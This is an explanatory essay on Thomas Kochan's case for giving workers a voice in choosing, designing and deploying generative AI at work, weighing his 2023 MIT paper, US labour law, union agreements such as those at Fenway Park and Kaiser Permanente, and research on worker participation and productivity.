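# Thomas Kochan's case for worker voice in designing and deploying generative AI

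## What is Kochan's argument, and what is it based on?

Thomas Kochan is an American scholar of labour relations. He is an emeritus professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a faculty member of its Institute for Work and Employment Research, a unit of the MIT Sloan School of Management. He argues that workers should help decide what generative AI is for in their workplaces, how developers design it and how employers introduce it. (Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code on request.)

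Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) set out the case in *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, which they wrote at the invitation of MIT's president and provost. The paper was one of 25 on generative AI's effects on society that MIT supported with seed grants, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI and Worker Voice*. Kochan's five co-authors include Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, and the roboticist Julie Shah. Kochan returned to the subject in July 2026, in a report on an AI agreement at the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente.

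Kochan and colleagues use "worker voice" broadly to mean any way that workers influence decisions about their work. It includes an employee's suggestion, a team reworking its routine with a manager, a union bargaining over a contract, a forum where workers' representatives meet with employers, officials or academics, and public policy on AI. This breadth makes the proposal relevant to offices that have never had a union, but it also groups together arrangements that bind employers to very different degrees. An employer can ignore a suggestion but not a signed contract, so evidence that one form of voice works does not necessarily apply to another.

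### The steps of the argument

Kochan starts from the claim that a technology's effects on work are not fixed in advance. "Technologies do not develop deterministically," he said in MIT Sloan's *Organizations need to integrate worker voices to maximize generative AI's benefits* (2024), a press release about the paper. The same tool can change jobs differently in different firms, depending on how each firm divides up tasks. The paper cites a study of call centres in which workers approved of AI tools that helped them serve customers but objected when managers used the tools to monitor their time.

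If generative AI's effects aren't fixed in advance, they depend on people's decisions, starting with what problem the tool should solve. Kochan and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. Whoever supplies the objective has a lot of influence over whether the tool leads to augmentation (helping workers do their jobs better) or displacement (doing the work in their place). For example, a vendor could use the same language model to suggest replies for a customer-service agent to send, or to answer customers without an agent.

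Kochan's argument also rests on workers' knowledge of how a job actually runs, including the parts that aren't in any manual. He and his co-authors use a phrase from research on the car industry, "giving wisdom to the machine", to describe the improvements that employees make while a new technology is being put to use. Involving workers should therefore produce more effective tools. It should also produce better jobs, because workers can point to the tasks that most need help.

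The authors also make an argument about fairness, which they take from the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. When workers have no part in technological change, investors and firms get the benefits and workers bear the burden. A firm that accepts only the argument about better tools might collect its workers' knowledge and keep both the control and the gains. Workers who expect this have a reason not to share what they know.

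Kochan and colleagues also think generative AI is unusually well suited to bottom-up experimentation, in which workers try out tools on their own tasks and propose uses instead of receiving uses that managers have chosen, because the tools are flexible. Once a company gives its staff an internal chatbot that can work with company data, an analyst or a clerk can find a use for it that nobody planned. Low cost probably helps too, since such a trial needs no new machinery, but Kochan and colleagues do not discuss capital investment.

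Armstrong himself warned in the MIT Sloan press release that a worker-driven approach "might emphasize narrow use cases", while managers look for bigger applications than front-line staff can readily identify. *How is this time different?*, an essay in an MIT newsletter on generative AI, describes cases that fit this warning, in which bottom-up uses changed how individuals worked but not the team's process. If that pattern is common, experimentation gives workers a real say over their own tasks but much less over the decisions that determine how many of them the firm employs. The 2023 paper treats bottom-up and top-down methods as complementary.

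### What the interviews found

The paper's new evidence comes from more than 50 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to an hour and most conducted in autumn 2023. The interviewees included 22 AI experts (private developers and academics), more than 20 business leaders in data science, technology and human resources, eight labour leaders, and five researchers who study how AI affects workers. Government officials also took part, but the authors do not say how many or report their views separately. The interviewers asked what had gone well or badly in developing or introducing generative AI, whether and how people were working with employees on it, and what the interviewees recommended. The authors then coded the transcripts, tagging passages by theme to find recurring points.

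The AI experts gave the bleakest accounts. A number of them saw a bias among inventors and vendors towards replacing labour, and one investor said this described "the vast majority" of the AI development they came across. People inside large AI firms blamed time pressure. Codesign, in which developers and workers design a tool together, takes months, and one interviewee said "there's just no time", because companies under market pressure want to launch their products as soon as possible.

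Another expert told of a colleague who had built a better machine-learning tool for breast cancer and could not get hospitals to adopt it. The colleague was puzzled, since the tool "could replace all the radiologists". The expert replied that this was the problem, because radiologists would not rush to replace themselves. The story supports a modest point, that selling a tool as a replacement gives the people who must adopt it a reason to refuse. But it is second-hand, the hospitals may have had other reasons, and nobody tested whether a version designed with radiologists would have done better.

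Kristin Burnham reported in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* in June 2026 that much corporate adoption still aims at automation, as these experts had described, meaning the same tasks done faster, cheaper or with fewer people. She also summarises a February 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Johnson and their MIT colleague David Autor, which distinguishes five types of technology by their effect on workers. They find that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, so a tool that helps people do their existing jobs, rather than displacing them, may still leave them no better off.

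Business leaders described several ways of choosing uses for generative AI. In some firms, managers with a budget picked the uses, or a task force of unit heads compiled hundreds of candidates in a spreadsheet. Workers in these firms might comment on how a tool fitted their routine, but only after managers had decided where and why to use it. Other firms trained a broad group of employees, or gave them a pilot tool, and then asked them for ideas. The applications were mostly small. At one large corporation, the pilot covered a single task that customer-service team members took turns doing and generally disliked.

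Kochan and colleagues identify two obstacles to drawing on workers' knowledge. Much of it is tacit, and workers may never have had to put it into words. Some workers also suspect that employers will use what they disclose to take away their jobs. Later research suggests that this suspicion changes behaviour. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a large online survey experiment in which full-time US workers withheld expertise once they understood that workplace data could train AI to replicate it. The draft is preliminary, and people may behave differently at work than in a survey. The finding still matters to Kochan's argument, because employers can't use knowledge that workers withhold to improve AI tools.

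The labour leaders told the interviewers that unions could not simply resist generative AI, any more than they could resist earlier waves of technology, and many shared the business leaders' enthusiasm for bottom-up experimentation. But some saw too few vendors and executives willing to involve workers while a tool's purpose and design were still undecided. One leader in the entertainment industry pointed out that the union had a contract with Hollywood's eight biggest employers but none with OpenAI, Microsoft or Facebook, the companies building the systems. Another representative said workers would experiment freely if they were given a share of the gains, time to retrain, and a promise of another position should AI take over a large part of their old one. Those terms come close to solving the problem of withheld knowledge, at some expense to the employer.

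The sample does not include frontline workers as a group. The paper draws their views from union leaders, managers and other people's research, such as the call-centre study and a survey in which workers ranked communication, training and a voice in how employers use AI as their top priorities. This is an awkward gap in a paper about who is missing from the conversation. It was also avoidable, since Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 54 participants from seven industries in the same year for *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries*. Union leaders can speak for their members with some authority, but union members are a small minority of American workers, and a leader's priorities may differ from those of a hotel housekeeper or a claims clerk.

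The authors also do not explain how they chose their interviewees, and they report opinions with phrases such as "a number of" and "many" instead of counts, so a reader cannot tell how common the bias towards replacement was even within the sample. They also already had a view on the subject. One of them had worked for several years with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, on an online course about worker voice in technology. The interviews are still good evidence of how developers, managers and union officials reasoned in late 2023, but interviews of this kind cannot measure how worker involvement affects productivity, job quality or the number of jobs.

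### Does a wider group of stakeholders produce more augmentation?

The paper's boldest conclusion is that the broader the set of stakeholders who define the problem, "the more likely" it is that tools will augment workers instead of displacing them. Kochan and colleagues infer this from their interviews and the wider research, which they write "suggest" it. Showing it would require comparing what happened to jobs when tools began with broad participation and when they began without it, and the interviews contain no such comparison. The paper's most prominent example of early worker involvement, a partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, dates from the same month as the paper and had no results to report.

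The inference is plausible enough, since people rarely propose their own replacement and a group that includes them should lean towards other uses. But "stakeholders" also covers shareholders and customers who want lower prices, and including them need not favour the workforce. Workers may also ask to automate chores they dislike, as the customer-service teams in the pilot might well have done, and an employer can later use the hours saved to cut jobs. Finally, consulting workers may change nothing if managers have no duty to listen.

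Shah told Meredith Somers, in *The secret to successful AI implementations*, that the most successful automation projects she knew were those where engineers worked side by side with people on the shop floor. Her testimony supports the claim that involving workers makes technology work better. It doesn't show how that involvement affects jobs, because a system that works better may need more people or fewer.

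### Why US workers have little say by default

Most American workers have no union representation. The 2023 paper put representation at about 10 percent of the workforce and 6 percent in the private sector, but those figures match union membership. Representation is slightly higher because some employees work under a union contract without joining. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) puts membership in 2025 at 10.0 percent, half the 1983 rate, and representation at 11.2 percent. In the private sector, membership was 5.9 percent and representation 6.8 percent, according to CEPR's *Union membership stagnated in 2025*. In finance, one of the industries from which Kochan and his co-authors drew interviewees, membership was 0.8 percent.

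Unions that are active on the technology may not be in the sectors where workers are most exposed to it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that the sectors where union members reported contract terms on such tools were not the ones where workers in general reported the most exposure to them.

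A union's legal rights over new technology are also limited. Under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on private-sector unions, an employer must negotiate over mandatory subjects of bargaining (wages, hours and working conditions) and normally may not change them before the talks reach agreement or deadlock. According to Kochan and colleagues, decisions to introduce new technology are not mandatory subjects, so the two sides discuss them only if both agree to.

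The law is less settled than that. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the act, explains in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* that an employer need not bargain over a change in the "scope and direction" of its business. It must still bargain over the effects on employees, and that bargaining could cover severance pay or retraining. In 1981, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this division to a company that had ended its contract with a nursing home, holding that the company had to bargain about the consequences but not the decision. The Court distinguished a 1964 case in which a manufacturer had a duty to bargain before replacing its own maintenance workers with a contractor's to save money.

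An AI system that takes over employees' tasks could resemble either case, and no NLRB opinion on layoffs caused by AI has yet settled the matter. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge raising the issue against a production company in May 2025, but other unions have withdrawn novel cases for fear of a bad precedent. They have reason to be cautious because the Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the board in 2026, and the board is set to rethink union-friendly precedents, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. The paper's statement of the law is therefore right about decisions that redirect a business but too definite about a system that an employer buys simply to cut labour costs.

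The timing of bargaining matters as much to Kochan's argument as the category. Bargaining over effects typically begins after the employer has chosen the tool and its purpose, and his argument gives the most weight to that choice.

American bargaining also happens mostly firm by firm, or even site by site. As a result, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank, a unionised company hesitates to bargain over new technology because its competitors face no such constraint. Employers can bargain jointly if all of them and the union consent, as the Hollywood studios did in 2023, but few industries routinely do. In November 2026 the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* called on Congress to lift the federal rules that stop states from authorising multi-employer bargaining over AI. Later that month, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective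 bargaining to protect workers from AI* called for stronger bargaining law, arguing, much as Kochan does, that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs.

Kochan and colleagues point to Germany and the Scandinavian countries for examples of an earlier and broader right to consultation. In most of these countries, employers must consult works councils before introducing technology that affects the workforce. Employees elect these councils to represent the whole workforce to management, including workers who don't belong to a union. Consultation does not give a council a veto, but German law requires the council's agreement for some systems, including those that can monitor employees. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* uses a case study of Deutsche Telekom to argue that legal rights and bargaining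 institutions are crucial if AI is to complement workers' skills. Kochan and colleagues ask for less in their 2023 paper. They want US labour law to change eventually, but in the meantime they rely largely on voluntary steps by employers, unions and universities.

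## How would workers take part, and which examples do the authors offer?

Kochan and colleagues divide the introduction of a technology into four phases and recommend a role for workers in each: defining the problem, designing the tool and the work around it, training, and a fair transition for people whose jobs change or disappear. In the first two phases, workers would mostly give advice, apart from trying out tools on their own tasks. But the fourth relies heavily on union contracts, which bind the employer.

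The customer-service pilot from the interviews can show how the phases would work. The unpopular chore in that pilot was only a small part of one or two people's jobs on each team. Kochan and colleagues do not name the task or say who chose it, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose the task is sorting customers' overnight emails and drafting a first reply to each.

### Defining the problem

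For this phase, Kochan and colleagues mainly recommend creating forums for whole industries or occupations, where government, business, academic and labour leaders would discuss the opportunities and problems generative AI brings to their field. The United States has few such forums. They recommend them because uses of AI differ so much between industries and the tools change too quickly for occasional contract talks to keep up. Workers' representatives could influence which problems developers work on, but a forum could not bind any employer or vendor.

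Their model is the partnership that Microsoft announced in December 2023 with the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America. Microsoft agreed to share information about developments in AI, the unions agreed to connect its developers with workers' experience, and both sides would work on policies to give workers the skills they need. The agreement also commits both sides to respecting employees' right to form or join unions, according to *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* article by authors from the AFL-CIO and Carnegie Mellon University. None of these terms requires Microsoft to change a product.

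Other developers have since made similar arrangements. In *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, an article prompted by Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, Kochan reports that the AFL-CIO and unions for teachers, communications workers and the building trades have formed partnerships with Microsoft, OpenAI and other large developers. The developers have a commercial reason to take part. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026), a report on the Kaiser Permanente agreement, describes a presentation on the teachers' work with OpenAI, which suggested that developers are "hungry" for this kind of contact with potential customers. Neither publication names a tool that a developer changed because of what workers said.

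The 2023 interviews revealed three decision points within a firm at which workers could contribute, two of them at this early stage. One is governance, the rules on who may use the tools and with what data. Many employers reacted to ChatGPT by restricting it on company networks and forbidding staff to enter proprietary data, then set up task forces to write more lasting rules. Early users helped write those rules in only a few cases. The customer-service team could help here because its members know what customers put in their emails, such as card numbers or details of an illness, which a legal department might not think of.

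The other early decision is the choice of uses, and Kochan and colleagues found three channels through which workers' ideas reached management:

- **Idea forums.** Team leaders invited staff to propose uses, and a central group then decided which to pursue. The marketing team at one company received so many proposals that it had to devise a vetting system afterwards.
- **Hackathons.** These are short events at which employees build prototypes. One start-up had been reluctant to focus on generative AI, for fear of delaying its main product, but its marketing tool came out of an internal hackathon.
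- **Internal chatbots.** Employees with access to a company version of ChatGPT could find uses for themselves.

In the hypothetical case, an agent might use the internal chatbot to sort one morning's emails and show the results at an ideas forum, and a colleague might build a rough version of the tool at a hackathon. Managers would still decide whether to pay for it, but their options would include automating the chore the team most wanted to lose. A manager with a savings target might have started with the phone calls instead. Armstrong told Somers that companies which take worker voice more seriously keep such a channel open to workers at any level.

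### Designing the tool and the work around it

For the design stage, Kochan and colleagues recommend that employers encourage workers to experiment with generative AI and share what they learn, so that everyone can agree on guardrails. They also recommend that employers make more use of participatory design, which means designing a system with its users from the start. Some organisations ask workers for feedback only once the basic design is in operation, when changes are harder to make.

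To make early involvement routine, the authors propose standing task forces or advisory bodies that review planned AI investments before deployment. Where there is a union, the company and workers' representatives would set up the body together, as Kaiser Permanente did with its Future of Work committees. Where there is none, the employer and workers would create an equivalent that takes continuous advice from a representative cross-section of the workforce. Either way, workers would comment on purchases and managers would presumably make the final decision, since the authors propose no worker veto.

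Armstrong suggested two further methods to Somers. Workers who know a process well can meet the vendor and explain what they need, or the employer can train them in generative AI or in software that automates routine computer tasks, so that front-line workers have technical expertise themselves. An employer that buys a finished product has less left to design, but Kochan and colleagues point out in the Kaiser report that workers can still influence the interface. Their example is a decision-support tool that asks employees to describe their own thinking, which might stop them from relying on it too much.

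Work redesign is the third decision point, and it comes up as soon as a tool takes over part of a job. On the customer-service team, someone has to check the drafts and deal with emails the tool has missorted. The team also has to decide what to do with the time saved. Agents may have relied on the morning sorting to notice that forty people had complained about the same faulty part. If so, they need another way to find out. A manager who had never done the sorting could easily miss this.

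The authors' best example of design work with front-line staff comes from hotels. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and other universities have been working with UNITE HERE, the largest US union of hospitality workers, on software that tells housekeepers which room to clean next. According to Issues in Science and Technology, they found that the software assigned rooms by guest priority and ignored the distance between rooms and the effort of different cleaning tasks. Housekeepers often push a 200-pound cart across very large buildings, so the assignments could make them slower and more tired. In later sessions, housekeepers helped sketch better versions, with easier ways to reach supervisors and features to stop managers from assigning too many rooms.

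The article credits feedback through unions with leading "many hotels" to reconsider how much control workers have over their room assignments, but it gives no count, and its authors come from organisations involved in the project. The hotels had installed the software before the researchers arrived, so the housekeepers were correcting a design that others had chosen. The software manages workers and is not a generative AI tool that they use themselves. The case is good evidence that front-line staff can spot faults that designers miss, but Kochan and colleagues make a broader claim about involving workers while a tool's purpose is still undecided.

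### Training

Kochan and colleagues want employers, unions and schools to teach workers and students to use generative AI, preferably through experience with the tools at work. They are especially hopeful about networks of peer trainers, whom unions would prepare to help their co-workers. The American Federation of Teachers was already making it a priority to show its members how to use generative AI in class, and the Communications Workers of America had a national committee on technology education and a growing number of local ones. In the Kaiser report, Kochan and colleagues recommend training a group of AI "peer advisors", because union members in a similar role had earned their colleagues' trust when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records.

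Peer trainers can also report what they learn back to the task force. An agent who helps colleagues with the email tool, for example, would soon learn which kinds of complaint it handles badly. Kochan told Somers about something similar in schools, where teachers learned to use the technology rather than banning it, and then suggested where it needed guidelines.

Training is third on the list, but workers need some of it first, because they can't say much about what a tool should be for if they have never used one. If a firm trains its staff only after buying a system, they learn to operate something they had no say in choosing. Union negotiators need expertise too. *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes agreements that unions reached in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania. The union leaders had relied on allied unions,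 federations or academics for technical support, and Partnership on AI concludes that they will probably need more of it to protect members against displacement in the long run.

### A fair transition

In the last phase, employers and unions would negotiate over what happens to workers whose jobs the technology affects. Kochan and colleagues list retraining, the chance to bid for new positions, severance pay, early-retirement incentives, and changes to pay so that workers share in the gains. They also want limits on monitoring, the use of personal data, and the use of AI-generated data to discipline staff. Some contracts already include such terms. According to TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025), casino workers in the Culinary Workers Union won severance pay in 2023 for members replaced by new technology, and Google Help workers employed through Accenture have a contract that bans software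 that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

The customer-service pilot could threaten jobs even though no one's whole job consists of sorting email. If the tool saves each of the corporation's forty teams ten hours a week, it saves 400 hours in total, the equivalent of ten full-time jobs. A contract could require the employer to cut jobs only as people leave, or to retrain agents and move them to more difficult cases. The pilot also raises the question of who owns what the tool has learned. Kochan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-generated prompts raised call-centre workers' productivity by about 14 percent, mostly by helping the less experienced. The system could do this because it had learned from what experienced agents knew. The authors ask whether workers who supply such data should be paid for it, but do not propose a rate or a method.

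The authors make only brief proposals to government. They eventually want labour law to support worker voice in the early stages of technology development, though they thought this would be difficult to achieve in the political climate of 2023. They also want tax rules to stop favouring investment in technology over investment in training, so that an employer choosing between spending a million dollars on software and spending it on training staff would have no tax reason to prefer the software. They do not specify which tax provisions should change. In the meantime, they looked to the Department of Labor, which was holding listening sessions under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

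#### The Hollywood contracts

The Writers Guild of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 and won terms on generative AI from the studios. Under the writers' contract, a studio can't use AI in place of a credited and paid guild member. It may give a writer an AI-generated draft to work from, but the writer receives the credit and the normal pay. Writers may use generative AI themselves if the studio agrees. Kochan and colleagues think the deal also benefits the studios, because material that AI produces alone can't be copyrighted, while a studio can own the rights to a writer's AI-assisted work.

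The actors' contract requires studios to get an actor's consent, and to pay, before using the actor's facial features or creating a digital replica. The union and the studios also agreed to meet regularly to discuss the use of members' images in AI projects, including to train AI systems. TechEquity notes that the writers' contract requires similar discussions about how companies use AI and plan to use it. Both contracts were due to expire in mid-2026, so these terms, the industry's first for generative AI, may no longer be current. They deal mainly with pay, credit and consent, and do not bind the AI companies.

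#### Fenway Park

Kochan took part in another of his examples. He writes in his article on the encyclical that he was a mediator in negotiations between Aramark, which provides food and drink at Boston's Fenway Park, and the workers there, whom UNITE HERE Local 26 represents. Aramark had been moving towards self-checkout machines for beer. UNITE HERE Local 26 (2025) objected in a press release that a machine can't do what a human seller does to make sure that buyers are neither underage nor drunk. Sellers' tips were also at stake. The local's president, Carlos Aramayo, told a Senate committee that a beer seller could earn more than $500 in tips at a single game, MeriTalk reported.

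The workers' contract expired at the end of 2024, and in July 2025 they walked out for a three-game series. This was probably the first union strike in the ballpark's history, according to WBUR's *Fenway Park and MGM Music Hall concession workers celebrate new labor contract* (2025). The dispute covered wages and schedules as well as the machines. Front Office Sports' *Fenway Workers Finally Reach Contract After Yearlong Dispute* reported that members approved a five-year contract that December by 246 votes to 35, and that union representatives said a mediator from MIT had made the talks significantly easier.

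The machines stay, but Aramark must provide one worker for every two, and union members will replace outside contractors in checking customers' ages. Kochan adds that the workers have a right to advance notice and consultation on automated beer sellers, along with job protections and fair compensation for those whose jobs automation may affect. Aramayo told GBH (2025) that fans would get their beer a little faster but "our members aren't gonna bear the cost of that", and he called the agreement a model for other workplaces. Aramark said only that it was pleased with an agreement that worked for both parties.

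In the 2023 paper's terms, this is mostly a fourth-phase success, because Aramark had already chosen the machines and the workers won good conditions for working alongside them. The right to consultation could give them an earlier say next time. The approach may also spread, since Aramark and UNITE HERE, according to the Kaiser report, have a company-level agreement that guides local talks on new technology at the many ballparks and convention centres the company manages. But self-checkout is much simpler than generative AI, and the workers reached their agreement after a strike and a year of bargaining, which would have been hard to organise without a union.

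### What if an advisory body has no power?

For workers without a union, Kochan and colleagues recommend task forces that offer "inputs and advice", which an employer can ignore. For example, if the customer-service agents on a task force asked the company to use the hours it saves for difficult complaints, the company could cut ten jobs instead. The agents would have no contract to enforce, and the company could replace the task force's members or abolish it if they made trouble.

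Consultation may even leave workers worse off if the employer uses it to claim their approval. TechEquity, an advocacy organisation, calls this "participation washing" and warns that token involvement can serve to endorse harmful technology. It argues in its report that effective voice needs enforceable legal requirements and protection from reprisals. A few union contracts go beyond consultation. The Transport Workers Union's agreement with the Central Ohio Transit Authority, for instance, requires the union's consent before the authority introduces autonomous vehicles.

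Sharon Block and Michelle Miller, of Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, argue in the Roosevelt Institute's *Democratically Deploying AI Means Letting Labor Lead* (2025) that workers' voice must be collective, carry enough power to "preclude employer domination", and come early enough to matter. They were not responding to Kochan, but they share his view that workers should help choose the problems AI addresses. Their example is Ylonda Sherrod, an AT&T call-centre worker with 20 years' experience, whose AI assistant nudges her about how to talk to customers. Her union could bargain over the tool only after AT&T had developed it. Block and Miller suggest that if she had been involved sooner, she might have asked for help in solving customers' problems during the call.

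The AT&T case shows that a union doesn't guarantee early influence, so Block and Miller propose measures beyond bargaining. They want "AI impact monitors", experienced technologists who would help worker committees audit new systems continuously. They also want compulsory transparency and bans on automated firing and unlimited surveillance. These measures would give committees information and some legal backing that the task forces in the 2023 paper lack, but legislators would have to enact them.

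US law also makes it risky for a non-union employer to create a stronger committee on its own. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate an organisation that deals with them on employees' behalf over pay or working conditions. In its 1992 *Electromation* decision, the National Labor Relations Board applied this rule to employee committees that a non-union company had set up on subjects such as absenteeism and pay. A technology task force that only collects ideas is probably safe, but one that negotiates with managers about staffing or monitoring may not be.

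Kochan's later work accepts much of the objection. In the Kaiser report, he and his colleagues write that effective voice requires formal structures that give workers repeated opportunities to influence important decisions, as well as leverage that encourages the other side to compromise. They observe that many organisations draw on workers' expertise to make AI systems work but give them no chance to shape the tools. Even firms that ask employees for ideas may not make them feel safe enough to share any.

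The authors still think non-union employers could adapt the processes Kaiser and its unions agreed on, and they warn that firms which impose AI from above will face resistance, delays and expensive redesign. Those risks give an employer a reason to listen when agents report that the email tool drafts bad replies, but much less reason when they ask to keep the jobs that a good tool makes unnecessary. The authors ask whether front-line input will be "meaningful" without a union or some other means of collective voice, and what could overcome managers' resistance, but they leave both questions open. In 2023 they had expressed similar doubt only about the fourth phase, calling non-union workers' access to transition protections an open question, but by 2026 their doubt covered the other phases too.

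## Does involving workers improve adoption and results?

Kochan and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that worker input makes organisations more likely to use generative AI effectively and jobs more likely to improve. This combines three claims, about adoption (whether people take up a tool more readily), performance (whether the organisation gets better results) and job quality, and any one of them can be true without the others. Staff may use a chatbot that saves no time, and a new system can raise output just by making everyone work faster. Most of the good evidence is about performance, and nearly all of it comes from studies of older technologies.

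### Car plants, clinics and nursing homes

MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, from whom the 2023 paper took the phrase "giving wisdom to the machine", compared 62 car assembly plants around the world. "Lean" plants kept few spare parts and little repair space, so faults showed up quickly, and they relied on trained teams of workers to solve them. Mass-production plants kept large stocks and left problem-solving to specialists. The averages were:

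| Type of plant | Hours of work per car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| High automation, lean | 22 | 49 |
| High automation, mass production | 30 | 79 |
| Low automation, lean | 35 | 73 |
| Low automation, mass production | 41 | 104 |

Among the highly automated plants, mass producers needed 36 percent more hours per car than lean ones, and their cars had 61 percent more defects. MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that automation improves results most in lean plants. Their averages only weakly support that conclusion, because high automation was associated with similar gains in both kinds of plant. Lean plants needed 13 fewer hours per car and mass-production plants 11 fewer, with about 25 fewer defects in both, and very few lean plants had little automation. *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance* (MacDuffie 1995), a later analysis of 62 plants, gives the idea firmer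 support. It found that combinations of personnel and manufacturing practices predicted performance better than the same practices did separately.

Worker participation is only a small part of what these studies measured. The 1992 score for lean production averages an index of inventory and repair space with an index of ten personnel measures. Two of the ten, membership of involvement groups and the number of suggestions, measure participation in problem-solving. The others include hiring criteria, performance-related pay and training. The six best plants all belonged to Japanese companies, which may have had other advantages.

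*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, a study of 26 steel plants, likewise found gains from a system of practices, including teams, training and job security, but none from single practices. A firm that only sets up an AI committee should therefore not expect the gains seen at lean car plants.

Litwin (2010), in *Technological Change at Work*, came much closer to testing Kochan's claim because he measured workers' part in introducing a specific system. His study, published in the *ILR Review* in 2011, covers 16 Kaiser Permanente clinics around Portland, Oregon. Clerks there could complete only about 40 percent of telephone bookings themselves, partly because doctors' schedules were out of date. In July 2005 Kaiser switched on new scheduling software in every clinic at once. Litwin combined about 43,000 patient survey responses, spread over 35 months, with a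 survey of 396 clerks and medical assistants.

Patients' satisfaction with the time they spent on the phone rose by 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) once the software was running. In clinics where staff reported involvement one standard deviation above average, the software's effect was 0.27 standard deviations larger, which Litwin puts at more than a 50 percent greater improvement. Involvement had no detectable effect except through the new software. Litwin thinks this may explain why decades of research have failed to show that participation reliably makes workers more productive. Its benefits may come mainly when people have to work out how to use something new.

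This is the best single piece of evidence for Kochan's view of performance, but it has several weaknesses:

- **Timing.** Litwin surveyed the staff once, two years after the software went live. People in clinics where it had worked well may have remembered their managers as better listeners.
- **What counts as involvement.** Half of the eight questions in his index are about help or training from a fellow union member. The other half are about influence, such as whether managers valued suggestions. Litwin reports that the individual questions give a similar picture, but with so few clinics it is hard to tell the benefit of a say from the benefit of a helpful colleague.
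- **Job security.** A national agreement gave Kaiser's unionised staff job and wage protections during the project, so the study cannot show what involvement achieves without them.

The clinics' staff also had no part in deciding what the software was for, but they did suggest improvements, such as keeping a patient's contact details on screen throughout a call. That is evidence for involving workers in design and training, but not in choosing the problem, which Kochan emphasizes most.

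In *Health Care Information Technology, Work Organization, and Nursing Home Performance*, Hitt and Tambe (2016) studied about 304 nursing homes in New York State, some of which had adopted electronic medical records. The systems raised productivity by about 1 percent and costs by about 2.7 percent. Homes that scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of collaboration, staff decision-making, suggestions and problem-solving gained 1.5 percent or more in productivity, with no adverse effect on cost. Hitt and Tambe found no effect on the quality of care. Their scale measures how a home organises work in general, so a home could score well without consulting its staff about the software.

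Much of this research comes from people close to Kochan. He co-edited the book that contains MacDuffie and Krafcik's chapter, and he and Emilio Castilla, his coauthor on the 2023 paper, commented on Litwin's drafts. These ties make evidence from other researchers more valuable, though they are no reason to dismiss the findings.

### Do firms and workers take up the technology more readily?

Giving workers a say does not seem to keep robots out of German plants, though employers might fear it would. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots*, used a national survey of employers to compare plants with and without works councils. The two groups were about equally likely to adopt robots, and among plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, they had similar numbers of robots per worker. In plants with councils, the share of powerful robots that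 work behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. This does not quite fit the idea that worker voice favours augmentation, since the alternative is often a cheaper robot designed to work alongside people.

The plants with councils also had higher value added per worker. Their lead over similar plants without a council was about 12 percent before the robots arrived and about 30 percent afterwards. But the first estimate is so imprecise that the gap may have been just as large before the robots, and Findeisen and colleagues say that this comparison between plants does not establish cause and effect.

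In *Work Practices and Employee Learning During Healthcare IT Implementation*, Avgar, Tambe and Hitt tracked requests for technical support at 15 nursing homes with a new records system and surveyed 962 employees. Requests fell faster in homes that encouraged discretion, teamwork, communication and training, probably because staff there learned faster, which fits Kochan's argument. But the practices also included high staffing levels, which may have helped by giving people more time to learn and more colleagues to ask.

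For AI, the evidence is mostly testimony. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) advises personnel executives to involve works councils early, because councils that help introduce AI "report higher acceptance and smoother workflows". The advice carries some weight because it comes from the employers' side, but it relies on reports from the councils, which have an interest in saying that their involvement helps.

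Greater use of AI doesn't always improve results. Kochan and colleagues describe an experiment in which consultants with generative AI performed 40 percent better on a product-development task than those without it, but 23 percent worse when they had to find the causes of a business problem. MIT Sloan's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance*, an article on a report by an MIT working group, lists overuse as a way for AI to fail, along with disuse and misuse. Workers who know a job well may be the first to see where a tool should not be used. If managers listen to them, use could fall while performance rises, and a firm that judges consultation by how often people log in could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

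### Do jobs get better?

Kochan and colleagues rely here on the call-centre study by Virginia Doellgast and her co-authors, in which workers liked AI that helped them but not AI that monitored them. The workers were giving their opinion of the tools, and it is unclear from the result whether they had helped to choose them. Treating the study as evidence for worker voice requires assuming that workers with a say would get more of the uses they like. Kochan and colleagues also cite a 2022 article by their MIT colleague Katherine Kellogg, on adapting digital tools locally without making people work harder, to support the broader point that new technology works best when employers redesign the work with the help of people who know it.

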